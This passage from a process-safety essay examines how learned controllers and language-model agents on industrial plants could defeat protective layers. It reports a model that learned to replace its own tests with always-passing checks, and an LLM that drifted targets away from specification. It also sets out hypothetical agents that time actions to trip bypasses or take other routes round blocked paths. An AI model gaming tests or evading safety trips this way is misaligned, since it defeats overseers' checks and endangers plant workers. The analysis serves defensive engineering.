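Two features are especially useful against misalignment. In *OperAItor*, which uses these gates, the model's diagnosis does not count as evidence, so the model can't justify an action merely by asserting a fault. *ADMITBench* also treats holding, verifying and escalating as proper answers, so an agent given an impossible task still has an acceptable option. In four *OperAItor* scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, for example, none of the single actions tested kept the plant within its limits, and the correct response was to escalate.

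The evidence for the gates is still limited. The August 2026 release of *ADMITBench* includes two plant profiles, both from the same project, but no model results or separate set of adversarial cases. When Vyas and Mercangöz tested the gates with one deliberately inadmissible proposal per scenario, the gates blocked 12 of 20. Four of those were attempts to bypass a protective function.

The gates also judge one record at a time. For an upper limit *L*, a normal value *s*<sub>nom</sub> and a predicted value *s*, *OperAItor* defines the safety margin as

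$$m=\frac{L-s}{L-s_{\text{nom}}}$$

On the heated vessel, the margin is 1 at the normal 120 °C and 0 at the 140 °C trip point. T4 rejects a proposal if the 30-minute projection crosses the limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 (4 °C) below what it would be with no action. If there is no overshoot, an agent that raises the target by 3 °C at a time would pass six times in a row and end at 138 °C, because each comparison starts from a plant that the earlier steps have already made hotter.

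The remedy is to compare each proposal with the approved target as well as the current one, or to cap the total change per shift. *OperAItor* has a fixed range for every target, which would also work if the range is narrow enough.

### Language models that set targets

This kind of drift has already occurred in simulation, with no sign that it was planned. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A conventional controller, which plans its moves with a mathematical model of the column, adjusted the flows. The bottom product was supposed to contain 1% of the lighter component.

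After a 20% increase in feed at one operating point, the model abandoned the specification in 6 of 10 runs, moving the target to follow the column as it drifted. In one run the lighter component was heading toward 69% of the bottom product. The prompt's instruction was to minimise error, but it didn't make clear that error meant distance from the original specification, so the model could easily reduce the error by moving the target. Adding one line to the prompt reduced the failures from six to none. The ambiguous instruction led the model to pursue the wrong goal, and the lower controller tracked each new target as competently as it had the correct one.

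Rosenthal also tested a gate that simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and checked it against nine limits. The gate accepted the early steps because each was stable and within every limit. Blocking later steps cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49 on Rosenthal's measure. But when the gate blocked a proposal, it kept the last accepted target, which had already drifted, and none of the runs Rosenthal checked returned to specification within the hour. In an earlier batch, the gate sometimes blocked the model's attempts to move the target back. The gate's reported detection rate is 100%, but Rosenthal says that this is true by construction and that the calculation excludes the harmful early steps.

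The number of blocked proposals is also a poor measure of misconduct. Of 590 blocks, 534 happened because the purity specification was set exactly at a safety limit, so tiny overshoots counted as violations. Operators who see hundreds of such blocks will probably stop reading them.

Replacing the conventional controller with a learned one would create a further problem, because a bypass could affect the learned policy through the target it receives, even with no bypass signal among its inputs. If a language model reads about a bypass in the shift log and raises the target for that period, the vessel runs hotter during the bypass even though the policy still has no information about trips. The policy's inventory and test results would be accurate, but they wouldn't describe the combined system. The owner has to test the language model and the policy together, with the documents that the language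 model will read in operation.

A learned policy might also mishandle targets outside the range it trained on, so a program between the language model and the controller should reject such targets and limit how fast and how far targets can move. The owner can also restrict when the language model sets targets. In Rosenthal's tests, the ungated model's error was about a third of the conventional controller's when moving the column to specification from an unusual starting point, but about ten times the conventional controller's when holding the column steady against disturbances. Using the model only for changes of operation would improve control and give the model fewer chances to drift.

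### Language models that write the controller

A language model can also shape a controller without helping to run it. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) lists controller design among the direct uses of language models. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) mentions LLM4PLC, which turns plain-language descriptions into programs for industrial controllers and corrects the programs using a verifier's feedback.

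Other systems write the rewards used to train a controller. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, built one that generates candidate rewards from a task description and evaluates them. They found that the average candidate fails, so a user needs many runs to find a good one. The choice of reward then depends heavily on the system's own evaluation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes ways such rewards go wrong and proposes a diagnostic check to use while refining them.

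A language model could pass a bad choice to a narrow controller through a single number in the reward. Suppose an engineer asks the model to write a reward that reduces trips on the heated vessel, and the model adds a penalty worth 100 steps of production for each trip. In the earlier worked example, a penalty of that size made defeating the trip the best policy. A well-meaning engineer could easily have written the same penalty, so nobody could infer a motive from it.

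A reward is usually short enough to read, but a simulator is much longer. If the simulator gives the whole vessel a single temperature, no test run on it would reveal the problem. The acceptance test offers no protection if the same model wrote it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers trained a model on coding tasks with write access to its own tests, and it learned to replace the checks with print statements that always passed. They gave it that access to study the behaviour, and note that restricting permissions is generally simpler than the fix they were studying. The equivalent on a plant is to have someone else write the acceptance test and keep it where the model can't edit it.

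### Judging a controller by what can change it

These cases suggest judging a narrow controller by the most capable system that can change it. The argument that a narrow controller is harmless depends on its inputs, reward and training, so it may no longer hold if another system can rewrite any of these. Volkswagen's engine computer had no concept of an emissions test, but the people who programmed it did, so anyone who judged the cars by the computer's abilities would have wrongly concluded that they couldn't cheat. An owner can apply this rule without a theory about motives by finding out who and what has write access to the controller.

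Taken literally, though, the rule covers too much. Many engineers now write code with AI assistants, so the rule would classify every PID loop whose settings an assistant had helped set as a possible adversary. That would put nearly every controller in the same class, which wouldn't help anyone decide where to spend money.

It also treats writing a controller as equivalent to operating one. A language model that wrote a controller's reward function in March and has had no access since can't respond to a bypass in June. It could have planted a behavior in the controller, but only one that the controller's inputs can trigger, such as running hot when the feed is steady.

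Capability is also an imperfect guide to danger. The weakest model in *OperAItor* had 13 stops without validation, while the others had seven. An owner who switched to a weaker model to satisfy the rule might get one that is less able to scheme but worse at operating the system.

The rule works better if owners judge a controller by the most capable system whose changes can reach it without an independent check. If a language model drafts a reward, an engineer reads it, and the resulting policy is checked with someone else's simulator and tests, the controller can still count as narrow. If an agent can retrain and install the policy by itself, the owner should judge the policy as part of the agent, even if it moves only a few valves. A model that only sets targets falls in between, because its knowledge and choice of timing influence the controller, but it can't move the process further than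 the limits on those targets allow.

The check has to be independent in practice. An engineer who approves a 2,000-line simulator after reading only the model's summary has not checked the simulator itself. Access can also change without anyone updating the inventory, for instance when a contractor connects a coding agent to the engineering workstation for an afternoon. After that, the owner does not know whether the controller is still the one the engineers judged until someone compares the installed program and its settings with the approved copy.

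## Setting how much adversarial margin to assume

After establishing what a controller can reach and who can change it, an owner still has to decide how much protection to pay for. The minimum is enough to handle ordinary failures. The *adversarial margin* is the extra protection the owner requires in case the controller chooses the worst action at the worst time.

Some engineers would say that the margin shouldn't depend on the kind of controller. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) argues that an AI may become dangerous when it has the authority to change how a reactor runs, and that understanding the reactor isn't enough to make it so. Once an AI has that authority, who or what starts a failure is "rarely the most important question", because an operator's mistake, a software defect and an autonomous AI's decision can all end in the same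 runaway reaction. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, would keep trip settings, shutdown logic and bypasses outside the authority of any AI or optimiser.

On this view, the distinction between narrow controllers and agentic operators hardly matters. If a small policy and a language-model agent can open the same steam valve, the vessel needs the same safety trip for both. That would be convenient because nobody would have to judge motives, which no instrument can measure.

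A trip's value depends partly on what it has to stop. A trip that works 99% of the time protects well against random faults, but poorly against something that knows when the other 1% occurs or can disable the trip first. An adversary's motives and knowledge therefore affect when the trip is needed and whether layers of protection fail together. The usual hazard studies leave this out. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), HAZOP, the standard method for finding what could go wrong in each part of a plant, assumes clear design intent rather than adversarial dynamics.

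Koelemij concedes much of this. In the same article, he warns that someone could manipulate an AI into making small changes that each look plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin. He also says that whether an action is safe depends on when it happens, and that risk emerges when capability combines with authority. This last point is hard to reconcile with the claim that authority alone decides the matter. The disagreement is narrower than it first looks, and two calculations on the heated vessel show where it lies.

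### The fastest rise a controller can command

Suppose the vessel now makes a hotter product, so the trip point has moved from 140 °C to 180 °C. Damage starts at 190 °C. Heating stops 6 seconds after the liquid reaches 180 °C, including the thermometer's lag, the logic and the closing of the valve. If the temperature keeps rising at *r* °C per second during that time, it overshoots the trip point by 6*r* °C.

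A steam valve that sticks open might heat the liquid by 0.5 °C per second. The temperature then overshoots the 180 °C trip point by 3 °C, peaking at 183 °C. The controller can heat the liquid faster by opening the steam valve fully and shutting off the cold feed at the same time. If that heats the liquid by 2 °C per second, the overshoot is 12 °C and the peak is 192 °C, which damages the vessel even though the trip works as designed.

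A programming error, a policy given readings unlike any in its training, a human intruder and a scheming agent could all send the same two commands, with the same result regardless of motive. Koelemij is right here, and the owner should fix the problem without asking which cause is likely.

But the original designers may well have missed it. Engineers call two unrelated causes of overpressure at the same time "double jeopardy", and Fluid Handling Pro's *Modern Design Considerations for Pressure Relief Systems* advises against using it as a basis for relief design. That is sensible when the causes are unrelated. If the steam valve and the feed valve each fail independently once in ten years, for an hour each time, the faults will overlap about once in 440,000 years. But a controller that sets both valves, even a conventional program, can produce the combination with one bad output. This is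 a reason to recheck old assumptions whenever one piece of software takes over several valves. Żaczyński (2025), *Przeoczone zagrożenie* ("Overlooked hazard"), a bulletin article from Poland's technical inspectorate, discusses double jeopardy in high-risk installations.

The owner could get the peak below 190 °C by making the trip respond in less than 5 seconds or act below 178 °C, or by putting a plate with a small hole inside the steam pipe to keep the rise to 1.6 °C per second. A lower trip point will cause more unnecessary shutdowns, and the plate will slow every start-up. Limiting the valve's movement in software is cheaper, but it protects only against a controller that can't change the limit.

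### Demands that arrive at the worst time

The second calculation concerns timing. Suppose faults that would stop the trip from working occur at a rate λ of 2 per million hours, and nobody notices them until the yearly test. The formula in HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* multiplies that rate by half the test interval *T*:

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}=\frac{0.000002\times 8760}{2}\approx 0.0088$$

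Technicians also bypass the trip for 20 hours a year while the vessel keeps running, which adds 20/8760, or 0.0023. The two figures can be added because, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, the average probability of failure on demand is also the fraction of time the function is down, and known downtime counts if the equipment keeps operating. The trip is therefore unavailable about 1.1% of the time.

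If one demand arrives every ten years, at random, the vessel has about 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.0011 accidents a year, or one in 900 years. (For now this ignores the relief valve.)

Multiplying the averages is correct only if demands are no more likely when the trip is down than at other times. If *d* is the demand rate at a given moment and *u* is the chance that the trip is unavailable then, the average accident rate is

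$$\overline{d\,u}=\bar d\,\bar u+\mathrm{Cov}(d,u)$$

The last term, the covariance, measures how much demands and downtime coincide. It is close to zero for a valve that sticks at random, so engineers can leave it out.

The bypass term dominates when an actor can see bypasses and choose when to act. If it acts once in ten years, always during a bypass, the trip is never available to stop it. The factor of 0.011 no longer applies, so the accident rate is 0.1 a year, about 90 times higher. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who acts only on days when the chance of success is at least some value *p*. A patient attacker sets *p* close to 1 and waits. The defender's estimate of average vulnerability is then a poor guide to what happens, though it would work well for a tornado, because a tornado's timing doesn't depend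 on how vulnerable the target is that day.

Testing the trip more often doesn't help much either. If the 20 hours of bypass are all for the yearly test, quarterly tests would cut the probability of a silent failure to 0.0022 but raise the bypass time to 80 hours, or 0.0091 of the year. The total stays at about 0.011, so the trip is as likely as before to be unavailable when a random demand occurs, and an actor that can wait for a bypass now has four opportunities a year.

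A controller doesn't need patience or any understanding of what a trip does to raise the accident rate, though. Suppose a narrow controller has learned from a bypass signal to run the vessel hotter during bypasses, and demands then become 100 times as frequent, rising from one in ten years to a rate of ten a year. If demands stay the same the rest of the time, the vessel has about 0.024 accidents a year, or one in 42 years. Multiplying the averages would predict only 0.0014 accidents a year. The records would do little to reveal the problem, because the average number of demands rises only from 0.10 to 0.12 a year and a bypassed trip doesn't fire.

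So the disagreement with Koelemij is more about information than motive. A controller can time a demand to coincide with a bypass only if it can respond to the state of the protection, and training or a goal has to favor that timing. An agentic operator can read the maintenance schedule, while a narrow controller needs a bypass signal or some other reading that reveals the bypass.

It helps to separate downtime from silent failures and downtime from bypasses, as SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) does by listing downtime separately from the probability of failure on demand. Until a test finds a silent failure, the controller can't time its actions to exploit it unless one of its inputs reveals it. Bypasses are visible, but the owner can limit the opportunity they create. Testing the trip while the vessel is shut down would remove that opportunity, but would lose up to 20 hours of production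 a year, or none if the test fits into a planned stop. The owner could instead hand control to a fixed formula with a lower temperature target during the bypass. That handover has to happen early enough for the effects of the learned controller's last actions to fade, since unreacted feed that it let into the vessel will still be there an hour later.

### Layers that fail together

Layer of protection analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of separate layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) works out what happens when an attacker can get from one layer to the next. In many plants, the control system and the safety instrumented system have their own sensors and valves but exchange data over a network. An attacker could break into the safety system directly, or take over the control system and reach the safety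 system through that network.

They applied the method to a simulated reactor that could overflow, controlled by real industrial equipment at Qatar University. They assumed that the control system would have one physical failure every ten years, the same rate as the demands in the vessel example. By the usual calculation, the safety system had to reduce the risk 113-fold. They then allowed for attacks, with a 0.3% chance that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds and a 4.3% chance that an attacker who has already compromised the control system gets across the link to the safety system. This raised the required reduction to 500-fold.

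If attackers can take over the control system but can't break into the safety system, the requirement is 117. So in this model a hostile controller adds very little by itself, and most of the increase comes from the loss of independence. Setting the link to zero in the formula, while leaving the direct attack at 0.3%, gives a requirement of about 210. Cutting the link is therefore worth more than doubling the safety system's reliability. Above a direct-attack probability of about 0.7%, no safety system is reliable enough, because break-ins alone use up the whole risk allowance.

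These figures are illustrative. Tantawy and colleagues based the attack probabilities on their own penetration tests and a public database of software flaws, and they acknowledge that researchers dispute whether anyone can estimate such numbers. Changing one probability by only 0.001 moved the required risk reduction by 15% in the safer part of the range and by about 80% near the limit. The model also leaves out timing, so an attacker who waits for a bypass would do more damage than it predicts.

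A narrow controller that can write only to two valves has a close to zero probability of crossing the link through software. The equivalent risk is that it could use the valves to cool the thermometer that the safety trip relies on, which network separation can't prevent.

An agentic operator may have several software paths around the safety layers. exida's *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattack* lists common ways one intrusion defeats several layers: bypassing a safety function from an operator's workstation, using one engineering laptop to configure both control and safety devices, and sharing login details. An agent that does engineering work could easily be given all three kinds of access.

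Closing one path may also send an agent to another. Pieters, Lukszo and colleagues, in *Reconciling Malicious and Accidental Risk in Cyber Security*, point out that the frequency of storms doesn't depend on how strong a power grid is, while the frequency of attacks does. Better defences may make attackers give up, which makes the benefit larger than expected, or choose a different target, which makes it smaller. An agent that can't raise a temperature target directly and goes through the recipe database instead is behaving like an attacker who switches targets, even if it is only trying to finish its task.

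### Protection that no program can change

The simplest way to keep a layer independent of software is to build it without any. *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) describes how to find where a plant needs this. Engineers go through the plant's existing hazard study and ask whether an attacker could both start each accident and defeat every safeguard against it through a computer. If at least one safeguard is out of the attacker's reach, they treat the accident as impossible to cause by computer. If every safeguard is within reach and the consequences are serious, they add one that isn't or require stronger computer security.

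Marszal and McGlone's first example is a vessel that separates liquid from fuel gas. An attacker could close the gas outlet valve to build up pressure, freeze the operator's display and disable the alarm, but couldn't stop a spring-loaded relief valve from opening. Marszal and McGlone argue that in a plant protected like this throughout, a trained attacker with full access to the control room could shut the process down but not physically damage it. They think such devices are a large part of why cyberattacks have done so little physical damage to process plants.

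On the heated vessel, suppose the relief valve fails to open once in 100 demands. Each accident rate from the timing calculation then falls by a factor of 100:

| Demands on the vessel | Accidents a year with the trip only | With the relief valve as well |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years, at random | 0.0011 | 0.000011 |
| More frequent during bypasses, from a narrow controller with a bypass signal | 0.024 | 0.00024 |
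| One in ten years, always during a bypass | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Against a patient actor, the relief valve gives almost the same protection that the trip alone gave against random faults, and nobody has to know which kind of controller is on the vessel. But the plant then relies on one layer where the designers intended two. The figure of 0.001 also assumes that the actor can't wait until the relief valve is out of service, so an owner should stop the vessel before isolating that valve.

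The factor of 100 also holds only if the relief valve is large enough for the worst sequence of commands. Sizing a relief valve for one standard cause, such as a fire or the loss of cooling water, is straightforward, but combinations are harder to assess, according to *Quantification of Double Contingencies in Overpressure Design Philosophy By Fault Tree Analysis*. Suppose the designers sized the relief valve for a stuck steam valve, which boils off 2 tonnes of vapour an hour. A controller might instead keep the vessel cool while unreacted feed collects, then apply full heat so that everything reacts at once and produces 6 tonnes an hour. The relief valve would open on time, but the pressure would keep rising. Its failure probability for that sequence is therefore 1, and the accident rate goes back to 0.1 a year. Something similar happened at Institute, where the relief system was undersized,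 although no adversary was involved.

Checking each command separately wouldn't find this sequence, because every valve position in it might be normal at some other time. Engineers can search for it in a simulator, as they do for ways to fool a trip's sensor, but with the second policy rewarded for producing as much vapour as possible. If the relief valve can handle the most vapour that policy produces, it can probably handle what the installed controller produces too.

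A device can also protect against hackers but not against the controller. Marszal and McGlone suggest duplicating a digital trip with a simple electrical relay, which reads the current from the temperature transmitter and cuts power to the shutdown valve without software. The relay still works if someone rewrites the trip's logic. But if it uses the trip's own transmitter, a controller can defeat both by cooling the thermometer. A relief valve responds to pressure, which is harder to disguise by adding a little cold feed in one place.

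Owners can't assume that older types of protection are free of software. Lampe (2024), in *On the Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, notes that manufacturers increasingly build digital functions into protective equipment, such as the relays that guard power grids. Lampe wants designers to ask, among other questions, where an analogue control could add to the protection that digital equipment provides. Owners have to ask this again after each replacement, because the new part may contain a processor that the old one didn't.

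### Cover that a plant may already have

Some plants have already prepared for the worst commands a learned controller could give, through consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). The analysis assumes a human attacker, who can do anything a narrow controller can do with two valves. If the owner responded by fitting a mechanical thermostat that closes the steam line, the thermostat will work just as well when the commands come from a badly trained policy.

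The protection is less complete where the owner relied on catching the attacker. Freeman and colleagues describe a Ukrainian power company that found an intruder in its office network months before the attacks of December 2015. The company failed to remove the intruder, but its efforts to do so may have spared it from the attack. A learned controller doesn't have to break in. It sends commands it has permission to send, from its own account and at its normal hours, so a system that looks for intruders won't flag them. Monitoring the industrial process for unexplained behaviour is more likely to help.

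A learned controller also acts on a vessel far more often than a human attacker would. A human may never attack a particular vessel, so its owner might reasonably accept a weakness that only a skilled intruder could exploit. But a learned controller acts on the vessel every few minutes for years. The owner should therefore review any risk the team accepted because it judged an attack to be difficult.

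The control-system security specialist Dale Peterson has criticised CCE for doing too little to reduce consequences. Peterson argues that if a skilled attacker will always get in, which is CCE's premise, all the effort should go into limiting what happens next. Instead, much of the method is a detailed but traditional study of weaknesses and attack paths, and its last step allows measures that only make an attack less likely. Peterson doesn't share the premise, and thinks owners can make a successful attack unlikely but not impossible. For owners who want something simple, Peterson suggests identifying the worst events a cyberattack could cause, then finding a way to reduce their consequences.

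This criticism is even stronger for a narrow controller. The owner has given it access, so studying how it might get in is pointless, and the inventory already lists the few things it can change. The two steps are probably enough. For an agentic operator, the mapping of systems and attack paths that Peterson finds too traditional is useful because the owner needs to know every route from the agent's accounts to the vessel.

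According to Peterson, a team from Idaho National Laboratory and the owner's staff needs six to twelve months to complete a CCE project. That much work is reasonable for a national power company but hard to justify for a factory's hot-water system.

### Three policies compared

An owner could treat every learned controller as a full adversary, treat narrow controllers as ordinary faults, or let the inventory decide.

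If owners assume a full adversary for every learned controller, a mistake in the inventory does little harm. Even if nobody noticed the bypass signal, the vessel still has protection that doesn't depend on the trip. Owners also avoid arguing with a vendor about what a neural network has learned.

Besides adding analysis and equipment costs, extra trips shut plants down by mistake. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook, calculates these spurious trips separately from failures on demand, with different formulas for different voting arrangements. If a plant has 20 trips and each fires falsely once in ten years, the plant will have two unnecessary shutdowns a year. Duplicating every trip and letting either copy act would raise that to four. Requiring two of three sensors to agree avoids most false trips from faulty sensors, but the owner then has to buy and maintain three sensors for each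 function.

False trips also make a plant less safe. Each is followed by a start-up, when vessels are cold, half full and outside their normal range. The explosion at Institute happened during a start-up. Operators who have seen a trip fire falsely several times will also be more willing to bypass it. Freeman and colleagues warn that any design change can introduce new risk, and recommend a cost-benefit review before making one.

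For the heating network in Darmstadt, this policy seems excessive. None of the controller's published inputs concern a trip or a bypass, and money spent defending against adversarial behavior by the controller would probably be better spent calibrating its thermometers.

**Assuming only ordinary faults for every narrow controller** is the cheapest policy and fits the methods that plants already use. It adds no trips, so it adds no spurious ones. It is also correct for many narrow controllers, because they can't tell when a trip is out of service and have no access to it.

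But the usual failure rate of one in ten years comes from conventional control systems, and there is no reason to expect a learned policy to match it. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* describes a hypothetical optimiser on a crude-oil unit, correctly designed never to exceed the equipment's limits. It learns that running very close to those limits yields 1–2% more product. This breaks no rule, but a sticking valve or a drifting instrument is now enough to push the unit past a limit. On the heated vessel, if running closer to the limit raised demands on the trip from one in ten years to one a year, the accident rate with the trip alone would rise from 0.0011 to 0.011. HSE's formula does not apply above one demand a year.

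The ordinary remedy for that problem is to measure the demand rate instead of assuming it. More seriously, the policy also treats a controller with a bypass signal as if it had an ordinary fault. In the example, the signal raised the accident rate about twentyfold, and an ordinary fault analysis would have missed nearly all of that increase.

When the inventory sets the margin, the owner adds protection for the specific ways the controller could affect timing or independence. A controller with no information about the trip gets ordinary treatment, while one with a bypass signal gets bypass protection. This keeps the number of extra trips, and therefore spurious trips, close to what the hazards require.

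This approach requires skilled staff to trace signals and check permissions, then repeat both after every retraining, and vendors may not want to answer their questions. Mistakes also do more harm than under the full-adversary policy. If the inventory missed a harmful bypass signal in one controller out of 20, the average accident rate across all 20 with the trip alone would be about 0.0022 a year per vessel, double what the owner believes. If one controller in 20 were a patient actor that the owner had mistaken for a simple policy, the average would be about 0.006.

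The inventory is still the best basis for most plants, provided that every controller meets two requirements regardless of its inventory entry. The trip must be fast enough for the worst rise that the controller can command. Wherever an accident could kill someone, there must also be at least one adequately sized layer that no program can affect. Both requirements make sense for ordinary faults too, and many vessels already meet the second because they have a relief valve. When both are met, an owner whose inventory is wrong loses one layer instead of all of them.

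An agentic operator needs more than this, because the owner can't list in advance everything it might learn. Brown and Cox show how guarding the most likely route can go wrong. In their example, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, and the defender can guard strongly against one plan or moderately against both. Guarding against B looks best unless the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. If so, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will learn B won't work and switch to A. Splitting the defence then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for guarding only against B.

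An agent that can read the plant's procedures can do this kind of research in seconds. For the heated vessel, this is a reason to prefer a relief valve that works whichever route the agent takes, rather than another lock on the route that seems most likely.

### From findings to assumptions

The table applies the inventory policy and its two general requirements to the vessel. If several rows fit a controller, the owner should use all of them.

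| Finding | When to assume demands arrive | Layers to count on | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow controller; complete inventory; no trip or bypass signal; writes only to its own valves | At random, at a measured rate | Trip and relief valve | Nothing beyond the general requirements |
| Narrow controller that runs close to limits or leans on overrides | At random, but more often | Trip and relief valve, recalculated for the measured rate | A penalty for the hazard itself at the next retraining; a lower operating limit until then |
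| Narrow controller that can influence the trip's sensor | When the sensor reads low | Relief valve only | A sensor that the controller can't influence |
| Narrow controller that receives a bypass signal as an input | During bypasses | Relief valve only during a bypass; both layers otherwise | Removal of the signal and a retest; until then, a shutdown or conventional control during bypasses |
| Narrow controller with blanks in its inventory | As in the worst row that the blanks allow | As in that row | Answers from the vendor, or tests that supply them |
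| Narrow controller built from a language model, or one that an agent can retrain and install unchecked | At the worst time | As for an agentic operator with the same access | An independent check of every new version |
| Agentic operator that only advises | At the worst time, if people act on its advice unchecked | Trip, if no one bypasses it on the agent's advice; relief valve | An independent display and a second source for bypass decisions |
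| Agentic operator that can change temperature targets | At the worst time | Relief valve during a bypass; both layers otherwise | Fixed limits on targets that the agent can't edit; no hot running during bypasses |
| Agentic operator that can change maintenance schedules, control code or accounts | At the worst time, with several layers down together | Only layers that no program can change | Removal of that access, or a full consequence-driven analysis before granting it |
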